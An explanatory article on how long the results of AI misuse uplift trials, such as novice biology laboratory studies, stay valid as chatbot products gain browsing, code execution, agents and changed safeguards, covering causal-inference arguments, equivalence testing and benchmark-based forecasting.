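# How long AI misuse uplift trial results stay valid as products gain new tools

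## How uplift trials work and why products change faster

A misuse uplift trial tests whether people with access to an AI system do better at a task relevant to serious harm than people without it. The best-known trials test whether someone with little training can use a chatbot to do biology laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Developers and governments use the results when they decide whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it. The trials take months, but the products change every few weeks. Before anyone has analysed the data from a trial of a chatbot that only answers messages, its developer can be selling one that browses the web, runs code and operates other software.

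### The parts of a trial

Uplift trials take their design from medicine. Researchers randomly split participants into two groups, called arms. The treatment arm gets the AI system, and the control arm gets only ordinary resources such as the internet. Because the split is random, the arms should not differ systematically in talent, schooling or motivation, so if one arm does better by more than chance would explain, access to the AI is the likely cause. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the general type as a randomized controlled trial of the causal effect of AI access or use on some outcome. A benchmark, by contrast, tests the model on a fixed set of questions without a human user.

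Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they pick a proxy task, which is harmless work that calls on similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, run by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted tasks such as keeping cells alive and producing a virus that causes no disease. Each task also needs a success measure, preferably one that an assessor can apply without knowing which arm of the trial a participant is in.

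Researchers often express the result as an uplift ratio, which is performance with the AI system divided by performance without it. For success rates, statisticians call this the risk ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate in the treatment arm ÷ success rate in the control arm

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people try a task with the AI and 15 succeed, while another 100 try it without the AI and 10 succeed. The ratio of success rates is 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5. This ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% also gives 1.5, but it adds one success for every 2,000 people who try, while a rise from 10% to 15% adds one for every 20.

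The ratio also leaves out the uncertainty. With a hundred people in each arm, the usual 95% confidence interval around 1.5 runs from about 0.7 to 3.2, so the AI could plausibly lower people's success rate or triple it. Researchers would report a null result, meaning that they found no statistically significant difference between the arms, but this doesn't prove that there is none. The same success rates with a thousand people per arm would narrow the interval to roughly 1.2 to 1.9. Few trials are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, on biology, cybersecurity, software and other subjects, and the median study had 110 participants.

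### What a result covers

A drug trial tests a compound that stays the same from the first patient to the last, whereas an uplift trial tests a configuration, which is everything the treatment arm used, including the model version, tools, settings and safeguards. Tools, or tool features, are what a product adds to the bare model, such as web browsing, file retrieval, code execution, links to other software, and agents, which carry out multi-step jobs for the user. Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations. In a chat-only configuration, the model answers messages but cannot browse, run code or act.

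The configuration in a trial may not match any product on sale. Active Site's participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI side by side, with the safety classifiers switched off, so their access was more permissive than an ordinary customer's. A later product may have stricter safeguards than the trial did, which would reduce uplift, and far better tools, which would increase it. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

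A trial estimates the effect of one configuration on one group of people doing one task, compared with the alternatives available to them at the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives reviewers a template for stating findings with that scope. For the invented case, the statement would read roughly like this: over eight weeks, access to this chat-only model raised novices' success on this task from an estimated 10% to 15%, compared with internet search alone, with a confidence interval for the change; any broader claim needs additional evidence.

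Developers usually want to make a safety claim, which is broader than a trial finding. A safety claim states that a particular deployed product does not raise a specified risk above a stated level, for instance that a chatbot on sale today does not meaningfully help novices make a known biological weapon. It covers anyone who can buy the product now, whereas the trial finding covers a set of volunteers in the past. To base the claim on the trial, the developer has to assume that nothing important has changed between the two, though several things might have.

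The most obvious change is to the model, which a developer can replace, or alter under the same name without telling anyone. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner about a cybersecurity study in which the model began refusing more requests than it had when the team designed the experiment. The team could no longer get the earlier version. That change made the product less useful to an attacker, so an old result can overstate the present risk as well as understate it.

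Even if a developer froze a product's configuration, trial results would still go out of date as users got better at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to show little uplift at first and possibly to succeed after six months of learning how to use AI.

The baseline that the control arm represents also changes over time. Active Site used firewalls to block its control participants from using chatbots and seeing AI summaries in search results. Outside the laboratory, those summaries are now part of ordinary searching, and the practitioners said that improving open models also change what people have without the product under test. Suppose success without the AI rises from 10% to 16% over a few years while success with it rises from 15% to 24%. The uplift ratio is 1.5 at both dates, yet many more people can do the task at the later one. One interviewee likened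 this to a boiling frog, because the reference point rises gradually and hides a large change in what people can do.

Tools are the main concern because a developer can add one without training a new model, and the addition can change what kind of product it is. When OpenAI first gave its chatbot a browser and a way to run code, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a bare model can only emit text. That text may contain useful instructions, but something else, such as a tool, has to follow them. A tool can also bring in information too recent or too specific to have been in the training data. Whether this helps a novice at a laboratory bench has to be tested, and the answer may well differ from tool to tool. A chat-only trial cannot provide that answer. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the effects once someone builds further tools on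 top of the models, such as easier interfaces or links to software that automates laboratory work.

### Two timetables

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, described the timing problem in a February 2026 post for METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of laboratory sessions began. Those sessions ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost six months later. Righetti writes that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

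Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Active Site added new models as it went, giving participants GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. This was a sensible way to keep the experiment current, but it means the result applies to a changing set of models.

Righetti thinks later trials can go faster now that the team has learned how to run one. Some delay will remain, because an eight-week trial still takes eight weeks and repeating it for a new product means finding new people. Researchers can easily rerun a benchmark on next month's model, as one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out, but they cannot rerun a trial as easily. This is part of why Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside benchmarks, rather than for every release.

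A product's tools and settings also change more often than its underlying model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list several changes that would have fallen within an eight-week trial starting on August 25, 2026. On the first day, ChatGPT became able to complete tasks on some websites that require a login. On August 31, its desktop browser began to work with tools that websites themselves provide. A new top model, GPT-6 Astra, started reaching a limited set of organisations on September 3. On September 14, OpenAI announced that it was ending a setting that automatically switched paying users to slower, more careful reasoning, so users who relied on the default would get less of that reasoning. Agents that keep working between conversations arrived on September 29. On October 16, a few days before the trial would have ended, some subscribers got a mode in which several agents work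 on parts of a job in parallel.

Counting every entry in the notes would exaggerate the problem, because some cover sticker packs and flashcards, and several of the stronger features went only to people on expensive plans. But a handful of the changes in those eight weeks affected what users could get the product to do, and at least one, the change to the default reasoning setting, probably made the product weaker for some people.

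### Major tool launches, 2023 to 2026

The developers' own announcements give these dates:

- March 23, 2023: browsing and code execution. OpenAI began giving a small group of ChatGPT users a web browser, a code interpreter and plugins for outside services such as Expedia and Wolfram.
- October 22, 2024: computer use. Anthropic released a public beta in which its model Claude looks at a screen, moves a cursor, clicks and types. In Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company described the feature as experimental and at times error-prone.
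- February 2, 2025: deep research. This ChatGPT mode spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading online sources and then writes a report, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). It began with the top subscription tier; by late April free users had five queries a month.
- July 17, 2025: an agent with connectors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a product that works on its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document in which the company reports its safety testing, lists the parts: deep research, a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside data and applications such as Google Drive. The Active Site trial was then three weeks old.
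- February 10, 2026: deep research with connections to any app. OpenAI made this change to an existing feature eight days before the date on the Active Site paper.
- May 22, 2026: shared agents for organisations. OpenAI (2026) made "workspace agents", which teams can build once and share, generally available on its business and education plans.
- September 29, 2026: always-on agents. OpenAI introduced "dots", each with its own cloud computer, and let events in connected apps set off automated tasks.
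- November 13, 2026: purchases. OpenAI's product release notes (2026) announced a wallet with which a dot can pay for things once the user approves.

OpenAI acknowledged at the July 2025 launch that the agent's expanded tools and wider reach raised its overall risk. It was referring mostly to users' private data and to malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards anyway.

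Developers can expect to be in that position often. For example, a developer may have a sound trial of a chat-only model in which the treatment arm did little better than the control arm, but now offer the same model with a browser, a terminal and an agent that works overnight. The old result is still true of the configuration participants used, but people who study these trials disagree about what the developer may still claim from it about the current product.

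## The view that a result holds only for the product tested

On the most cautious view, a trial result applies only to the product tested. Once the product has a new tool, a new filter or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the developer may claim nothing about it from the old result, and someone has to test it again. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes close to this position, advising readers to treat a single study as informative about one configuration and not about the effects of AI in general.

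### A changed product as a different treatment

The argument for this view comes from causal inference. Each participant has two possible results on a task, Y(1) with the AI system and Y(0) without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so a trial compares the average Y(1) in the treatment arm with the average Y(0) in the control arm. But Y(1) has a single value for each participant only if "with the AI system" means one thing. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states this assumption as "no other versions of the treatment" and warns that treatments with complex components can violate it. A chatbot with a search tool, a code runner, a filter and a system prompt is a treatment of this kind.

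VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work through the case of surgery. A patient may do well under one surgeon and badly under another, so the patient's result "with surgery" has no single value until someone names the surgeon. Researchers tend to mention this assumption only in studies without randomization, but it matters for interpreting randomized trials too. One solution is to write the version into the notation, so that each patient has a separate possible result for each surgeon. Written the same way, a trial of a chat-only product estimates

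average of Y(1, chat-only) − average of Y(0)

and a claim about the same product with a browser needs

average of Y(1, browsing) − average of Y(0)

These differ by the average of Y(1, browsing) minus the average of Y(1, chat-only), and nobody in the trial had the browsing version. Randomization makes the two arms comparable but gives no information about a product that neither arm used. In the invented trial above, success rose from 10% to 15%. Adding a browser might raise the 15% to 25%, or a stricter filter released with the browser might cut the 15% to 11%. The trial data are equally consistent with both outcomes, and recruiting ten times as many people for the same trial would not help tell them apart.

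A loose label can hide variation in what was tested. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early or continue for months, feed by breast or by bottle, and do or don't use supplements. The paper warns that such variation affects how results carry over to new settings, in ways that may be hard to predict. The label "access to ChatGPT" covers at least as much variation.

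This argument doesn't show that every update creates a new treatment. If two versions would give every person the same outcome, VanderWeele and Hernan count them as one treatment for practical purposes, though only for that outcome. A new sticker pack is unlikely to change anyone's success at laboratory work. A browser might greatly improve how well a novice plans an experiment without affecting how steadily they handle the equipment. Under this argument, a developer who says that a change makes no difference has to supply evidence, because that is a factual claim about the new product that the old trial didn't test.

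There are also good reasons to average over versions on purpose. A patient who can't choose a surgeon wants to know how surgery goes on average, and no health system can send everyone to its best surgeon. Active Site's result is a similar average, because the models changed during the trial. But the surgical average is useful because future patients will have roughly the same surgeons. A product released after a trial is more like a surgeon hired after the study closed, whose results aren't in the average.

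### What practitioners and repeat trials show

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 had run into this problem in their own work. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed looked at worst-case misuse. The researchers sorted the difficulties into nine challenges and rated how much each one stems from the nature of language models. Only "intervention fidelity", or whether participants receive the treatment that the study design specifies, got the top rating. Older kinds of trial offer little precedent for a treatment that its provider can change without notice partway through.

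The paper's Expert N, the cybersecurity practitioner whose model began refusing more requests, had started designing the experiment when publicly available models could run code and install Python tools. Expert N said that a team that missed such an update during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

How much an update during a trial harms the results depends on who gets it. If only some participants have the new version, the treatment varies within the arm and the comparison becomes unreliable. If everyone gets it on the same day, the comparison can stay fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system over those weeks. Access to fixed snapshots would keep the model unchanged during a trial, but not after it.

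Interpreting results across models and time would remain a separate challenge even if the product never changed. Expert A, from an independent research institution, said that people often treat two questions as one. The first is how well people use AI for a task now. The second is how well they would do if a company launched this model and people became much better at using AI over the next few years. A release decision usually depends on the second, but an eight-week trial measures only current performance.

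These interviews describe how studies go wrong but don't measure how much results change. Paskov and colleagues do not conclude that old results are worthless. They recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs, combined with forecasting and scenario analysis where the question changes faster than any study can answer it.

Two software engineering trials give a rough idea of how much a result can change. METR (2026) first tested experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that tasks took them 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). It began a second trial that August with newer tools, as more developers were adopting coding agents. Among the ten developers who returned, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

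Someone who relied on METR's first result in early 2026 may have been wrong even about the direction of the effect. But both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the change. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR thinks the trial underestimated the speedup because of these missing tasks and people. Models, tools and working habits all changed between the two trials, so comparing them can't show how much the tools contributed.

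### Putting a date on the claim

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, proposes the more workable rule of limiting a claim's wording and leaving the result alone. A statement that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 stays true, whereas "Large language models achieve 68%" applies the same measurement to a changing set of systems. Iacono therefore separates the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after the systems have changed.

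The July 2026 paper includes an audit of 40 studies that appeared over the previous year. At publication, the newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old (395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family already had a successor. Only seven studies identified the exact version they tested, and only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the 40 for variety and coded them alone, so the counts aren't estimates for the whole field.

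*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit of 18,574 papers, found similar habits. It estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Readers who don't know which settings a study used can't tell whether a new product's settings differ.

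Neither audit shows that the old findings were wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The audits also provide little evidence about tools. Iacono uses the term "system distance" for changes in search, retrieval, memory, tools and routing, but the audit counted only days.

Iacono sorts claims into four types. The examples here apply them to the invented trial:

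| Type of claim | Example | How fast Iacono expects it to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | This chatbot can't get a novice through the task | Fast, after a major new model or a material change in the test set-up |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | The product on sale refuses the dangerous parts of the task | Fast, after a change in the product, its policies or how people reach it |
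| Error patterns and mechanisms | Novices fail because they can't tell good advice from bad | Varies; the pattern may persist when the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Novices come to trust the chatbot over written instructions | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

A safety claim about a product on sale covers both capability and deployed behaviour, so under this scheme it is among the claims that age fastest. Iacono asks authors who make such claims to add a note when a journal accepts their paper. The note lists relevant new models and system changes since data collection ended, and explains which conclusions they might affect. If a claim is both consequential and likely to change, Iacono also wants a bridge, a rerun of a small part of the evaluation on the newer system. The authors choose the cases in advance, favouring those most able to overturn the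 conclusion, and justify their choice by the task and the stakes.

Suppose the invented chat-only trial ran in the spring of 2026 and the developer now cites it for a product that browses. Iacono's fill-in statement would come out roughly like this:

Between March 2 and April 26, 2026, participants used one dated version of the model through the ordinary chat window, with the standard safeguards on and no browsing, code execution or agents. The results apply to that configuration. The central claim is about how a deployed system behaves, and since April 26 the developer has turned on browsing for all users and changed its filters. The team has not rerun any part of the trial with browsing, so it is unknown whether the conclusion still holds. The next review is due before the developer cites the result again.

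Iacono's template describes the conclusion as stable, weaker or changed. A team that has rerun no tests can't honestly choose any of these, which is why the example has "unknown". The developer can then either limit its claim to the chat-only version or run a bridging test.

A bridge is harder to build for an uplift trial than for a benchmark, because the cases include people. The team could search its chat logs for steps where participants got stuck for lack of current information, since a browser seems most likely to help there. It could then have 20 new novices try those steps with the browsing product. If 15% of people had succeeded at them in the original trial, the team would expect three successes if browsing made no difference and six if it doubled the rate. But even if the rate had doubled, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing three or fewer successes and wrongly concluding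 that nothing had changed. Iacono leaves open whether small bridges predict the result of a full rerun.

### If every result expires

Taken literally, the strict view would leave decision-makers with no usable evidence from long trials. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, looked at 741 AI-related research efforts in an economics trial registry. Their planned length averaged 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of leading models. If results lapsed at the next release, those of the Active Site trial would have been invalid before its last session. The rule also offers no alternative for a developer who has no valid evidence about people but still has to decide whether to release the product.

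Social scientists have had the same argument in more general terms. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argued that when the things researchers study change quickly, the decay of old knowledge can become a large source of error. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, summarises a later version of the argument, which is that analysts generally can't produce findings that hold in the future without making strong assumptions. The reply suggests this may be too pessimistic about research in practice. Anyone deciding on a release has to assume something about the new product, so it makes sense to ask which assumptions an old trial can support.

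Some of what a trial measures does not depend on the product. In the invented example, 10% of novices succeeded with ordinary internet access, and adding a browser to the chatbot doesn't change that figure. It shows how hard the task is without the chatbot and provides a baseline for later results. Comparing across trials is less reliable than comparing within one, because later volunteers may be more able and the success rate with ordinary internet access changes over time. Even so, if 60% of a similar group succeeded with the new product, differences in recruitment would be unlikely to explain the whole gap.

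An explanation of why participants failed can also remain valid after the model they used is replaced. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews because researchers need to understand mechanisms before they can generalise beyond one tool, task and group of people. If the logs showed that most novices failed because the model's information was out of date, a browser could fix that, and the old result would offer little reassurance about a product that had one. If the novices had correct instructions but failed at the handwork, a browser would help less. Even then, the finding might not hold for a product that uses a phone camera to correct the user's movements.

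In *Trials of Intervention Principles* (2015), Mohr, Schueller and colleagues built a trial method for health apps around this idea. Researchers who freeze an app's software often validate a tool that is out of date by the time the results appear, so Mohr and colleagues propose testing a principle while allowing the software to change. In a trial of whether goal-setting, monitoring and feedback increase exercise, for example, the developer could replace typed entries with automatic sensing. The researchers write down in advance what must stay fixed, and no change may introduce a competing principle.

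For a chatbot, the principle might be that written advice helps novices do practical work. This arguably still covers a chatbot with a browser that improves its advice, but it does not cover an agent that does part of the work. Mohr and colleagues wanted to know whether a helpful effect lasts as an app improves, whereas a developer relying on a null result needs the lack of an effect to last. That is harder, because better tools tend to increase uplift. If a trial found substantial uplift from chat alone, it would be easier to apply that result as a warning about the same model with a browser and unchanged safeguards.

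## The view that an older result can be carried forward

Even if a new tool creates a new treatment, an older trial can still limit what is reasonable to believe about the product. One approach is to reason from the original result, since a new tool may not change the conclusion if the trial found large uplift or ruled it out by a wide margin. Alternatively, the developer can use a bridging test, which is a cheaper test such as a benchmark, to argue that the older result still holds for the newer product.

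### Why findings of uplift last longer

Suppose a trial finds that a chat-only product raises novices' success rate on a task from 10% to 30%, and the developer then adds a browser but changes nothing else. Anyone who finds the browser unhelpful can ignore it and work as the trial participants did, so the success rate should stay near 30% or rise. The finding of substantial uplift would therefore still apply, but a finding of little uplift would no longer hold if people did much better with the browser.

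This argument assumes that people ignore tools that don't help them, but they don't always. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The control arm could use whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The others had to consult a language model at least once. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control arm. So access to an AI system can make people do worse, at least when they have to use it.

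Tighter safeguards can also make a warning from an earlier trial out of date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial of a model before release. In the trial, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon had set a threshold for "material uplift" in advance, and only the radiological plans reached it. The company then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The original result doesn't describe the safeguarded model, though it may still matter if users get around the safeguards.

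Uplift also falls when ordinary resources improve. If better search raises the share of novices who succeed without the product from 10% to 20%, while 30% still succeed with it, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. The older result would then overstate the product's contribution, but not how many people are capable of harm.

### How much room a null result leaves

A null result can survive a new tool if its upper bound is low enough. The upper bound is the largest uplift that is still reasonably compatible with the data. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues put it at 2.62. Suppose a developer claims that uplift stays below 5, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. If success without the product stays the same, then

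largest tolerable gain from tools = 5 ÷ 2.62 ≈ 1.9

With a limit of 5, the claim holds as long as the new tools multiply the success rate of the product's users by less than 1.9. That limit is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a limit of 3, the tools could multiply success by only 1.15, and with a limit of 2, the trial wouldn't support the claim even without new tools.

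A factor of 1.9 may sound generous, but most projects have several steps, and gains at successive steps multiply. Imagine a project in which someone has to find a method, choose the right materials and carry out the procedure. If half the people who reach each step get through it, 12.5% finish. If new tools multiply the success rate at each step by 1.3, from 50% to 65%, about 27.5% finish:

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

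This exceeds the margin, since 2.62 × 2.2 is about 5.8. The uplift would stay within the margin if the tools improved each of three steps by at most 24%, or each of ten steps by at most about 7%.

Compounding has limits. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if 80% of people already get through a step, no tool can multiply that by more than 1.25. A tool may also help at some steps and not others. If a browser multiplied success by 1.3 at each of the two planning steps but did nothing for the practical work, success overall would rise by a factor of about 1.7, which is within the margin. The gain could be smaller still if the extra people who reach the practical work are less able than those who would have reached it anyway. A developer who relies on these limits needs evidence about each step, including evidence that the tool does nothing for the practical work.

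The estimated gain from the tools is also uncertain. Suppose a small test finds that they multiply success by 1.4, with an upper bound of 2.3. If the errors in this estimate and the laboratory trial's are independent, the usual calculation, starting from the trial's central estimate of about 1.4, gives a combined upper bound of about 4.4. This is below the limit of 5, so the claim would pass, provided that the small test used similar people and tasks. Multiplying the two upper bounds would give about 6, which is too pessimistic because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

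### Why a null result needs an equivalence test

If a developer reports only that a trial found "no significant difference", readers can't work out the margin. The invented trial from earlier, with 100 people in each arm, had a confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.2. With the same success rates but only 20 people in each arm, the result would still be null, but the interval would run from about 0.3 to 8. Only the larger trial supports a claim that uplift is below 5, with some room for new tools to increase it.

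An equivalence test makes this difference explicit. An ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers choose in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data contradict an effect of that size. The common version, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the effect is below an upper limit and above a lower one. A safety claim mostly needs the upper check, because it would not be a safety concern if the AI made attackers less successful. Researchers can do this check by seeing whether the top of the confidence interval is below the upper limit.

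A trial meant to cover future tools needs a stricter limit than the one in the safety claim. If new tools multiply success by 2.2, a chat-only product would need uplift below about 2.3 to stay below 5 once they are added. With success rates of 10% and 15%, as before, bringing the top of the interval down to that level would take roughly 330 people in each arm, six times the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues examined. Even if those were the true success rates, the trial would fail about half the time by chance.

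Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for null results because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise suggests considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect. It also recommends a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. This reduces false positives but produces more null results, which developers might misread as evidence of safety.

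Amazon's trial has a similar problem. To count as material uplift, a gain had to equal at least 10% of the grading scale, appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to revise old ones, and be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each measure when there are many. The biological plans didn't meet this standard, but that doesn't show that biological uplift was below a stated limit. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and they ask researchers to publish the uncorrected figures too.

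Some researchers think formal tests are the wrong approach. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a team that tried out a trial protocol on volunteers concluded that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". The team argues that regulators and designers don't currently face a single yes-or-no decision, and would learn more from a description of how AI changes what people do. Such a description could help show which steps a browser would affect. But a developer who claims that uplift is below some level needs a numerical upper bound, which a description can't provide.

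### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a bridging method. They suggest using a regression to forecast a new model's uplift from trials of older ones:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, and each BM is the model's score on one benchmark. Each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point and the others stay the same. Researchers would collect the ratios from past trials, find the benchmark scores of the models in those trials, and choose the values of β that fit best. For a new model, they would only run the benchmarks and put the scores into the formula. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift passes a preset threshold.

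Suppose one trial found uplift of 1.5 with a model that scored 40% on a biology benchmark, and another found 2.0 with a model that scored 60%. A straight line through these results predicts 2.5 for a model that scores 80%. But a line fits any two points perfectly, so researchers would need many comparable trials to tell how far to trust the forecast.

Few public uplift ratios are available. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, but only five include numerical ratios, for a total of nine ratios across several tasks. Ratios can also vary for a single model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 in two reports on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, and 1.32 for a task about reconstructing a virus. A regression on the model's benchmark scores would predict the same ratio for all three.

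Newer trials add data but aren't easy to pool. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems and report that access to AI made them 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the uplift ratio as defined here is closer to 3.5. The uplift ratio also varied by task, from about 5.4 on a set of virology questions to 0.9 on a long design problem where both arms had the key scientific paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. Following that advice would leave even fewer trials for each regression.

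Models also now score near the maximum on many benchmarks, where a gap of two points may hide a large difference in ability. In a post for METR, Righetti explains that companies could once help rule out risk by pointing to biology benchmarks on which AI did worse than experts. AI systems now beat experts on most of them. Harder benchmarks would help, and Vaccaro and colleagues hope their method will encourage people to build ones that predict uplift. But researchers can't add a new benchmark to the regression until they have run it on the models from past trials, some of which may no longer be available.

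### When people use the models

Most benchmarks test a model without a user, and people using a model often do worse than the model does alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49% on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices with access to several models averaged 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the novices did better than the best model, scoring 28% to its 21%. So no fixed reduction converts a model's score into the score of a person using it.

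The best test of whether uplift rises with model quality comes from office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. On analytical tasks, however, the work of people with AI averaged about 4.3 on a seven-point quality scale whether their model was weak or strong, even though grades for work that models did alone rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

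A regression based on the models' own grades would have predicted an increase in quality that didn't happen, though it might have been right for other kinds of work. In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), translators' grades rose by a quarter of a point for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer can't tell in advance which pattern laboratory work will follow.

Merali's result is a particular problem for carrying forward chat-only trials. If users limit the combined performance, a better model may add little while people still do much of the work themselves. An agent that takes over that work could then raise uplift suddenly, and a regression fitted to chat-only trials would not predict the increase. Merali's participants used a text chatbot with limited access to tools, and Merali cautions that the results may underestimate current models, especially on jobs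 that require several tools.

Bean and colleagues tested benchmarks more directly by comparing people's results in the medical scenarios with the models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. The researchers also ran the scenarios with another language model playing the user. These simulated users did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the real people's results. Because the study covered only three models, it is better evidence about which scenarios people find hard than about whether a better model helps them more.

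Benchmarks were a poor guide in biology too. Before the Active Site trial, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the main laboratory workflow. Fewer than 7% did so in either group. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work was, but they may not have been wrong about the ratio between the groups' completion rates. They predicted 2.25, which falls within the trial's confidence interval.

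Amazon's trial shows that even expert-quality advice doesn't reliably predict uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction expert level or better in 69% of the chemical conversations they rated and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone can't predict such differences. Vaccaro and colleagues would partly agree, since they propose separate sets of benchmarks for biology and cybersecurity.

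Supporters of bridging can reply that a regression is supposed to learn these mismatches. If a benchmark doesn't predict uplift, more trials should push its coefficient towards zero. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that current studies are too sparse and inconsistent to guide policy with confidence. They want every trial to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and where possible to vary access to tools, retrieval and agents. Government AI institutes would then collect the results in secure registries. If enough trials gave some participants a browser and others the same model without one, researchers could add the browser to the regression as a separate predictor. This is a sensible way to build a forecasting method, but a developer can't yet use that method to support a claim about a product on sale.

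### Trials every six months

Righetti's proposal of twice-yearly trials relies less on statistics. The trials would check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every model still give a good idea of what people can do with a model's help. Suppose a July trial finds little uplift from a model with certain benchmark scores. Until the next trial in January, a developer could cite that result for models with similar scores, but it would be weaker evidence for a model that scored much higher. The result would also not cover a browser tool launched in September unless the July trial had included something similar.

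Trial costs are comparable to benchmark costs. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts two leading biology benchmarks at $2.9 million and an estimated $0.4 million. Models often beat a new benchmark within months, which makes the yearly costs more comparable. According to METR, the main shortage is of skilled people to run trials. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so giving participants an extra model is easy. Measuring the separate effect of that model or of a new tool is harder, because each group needs enough people.

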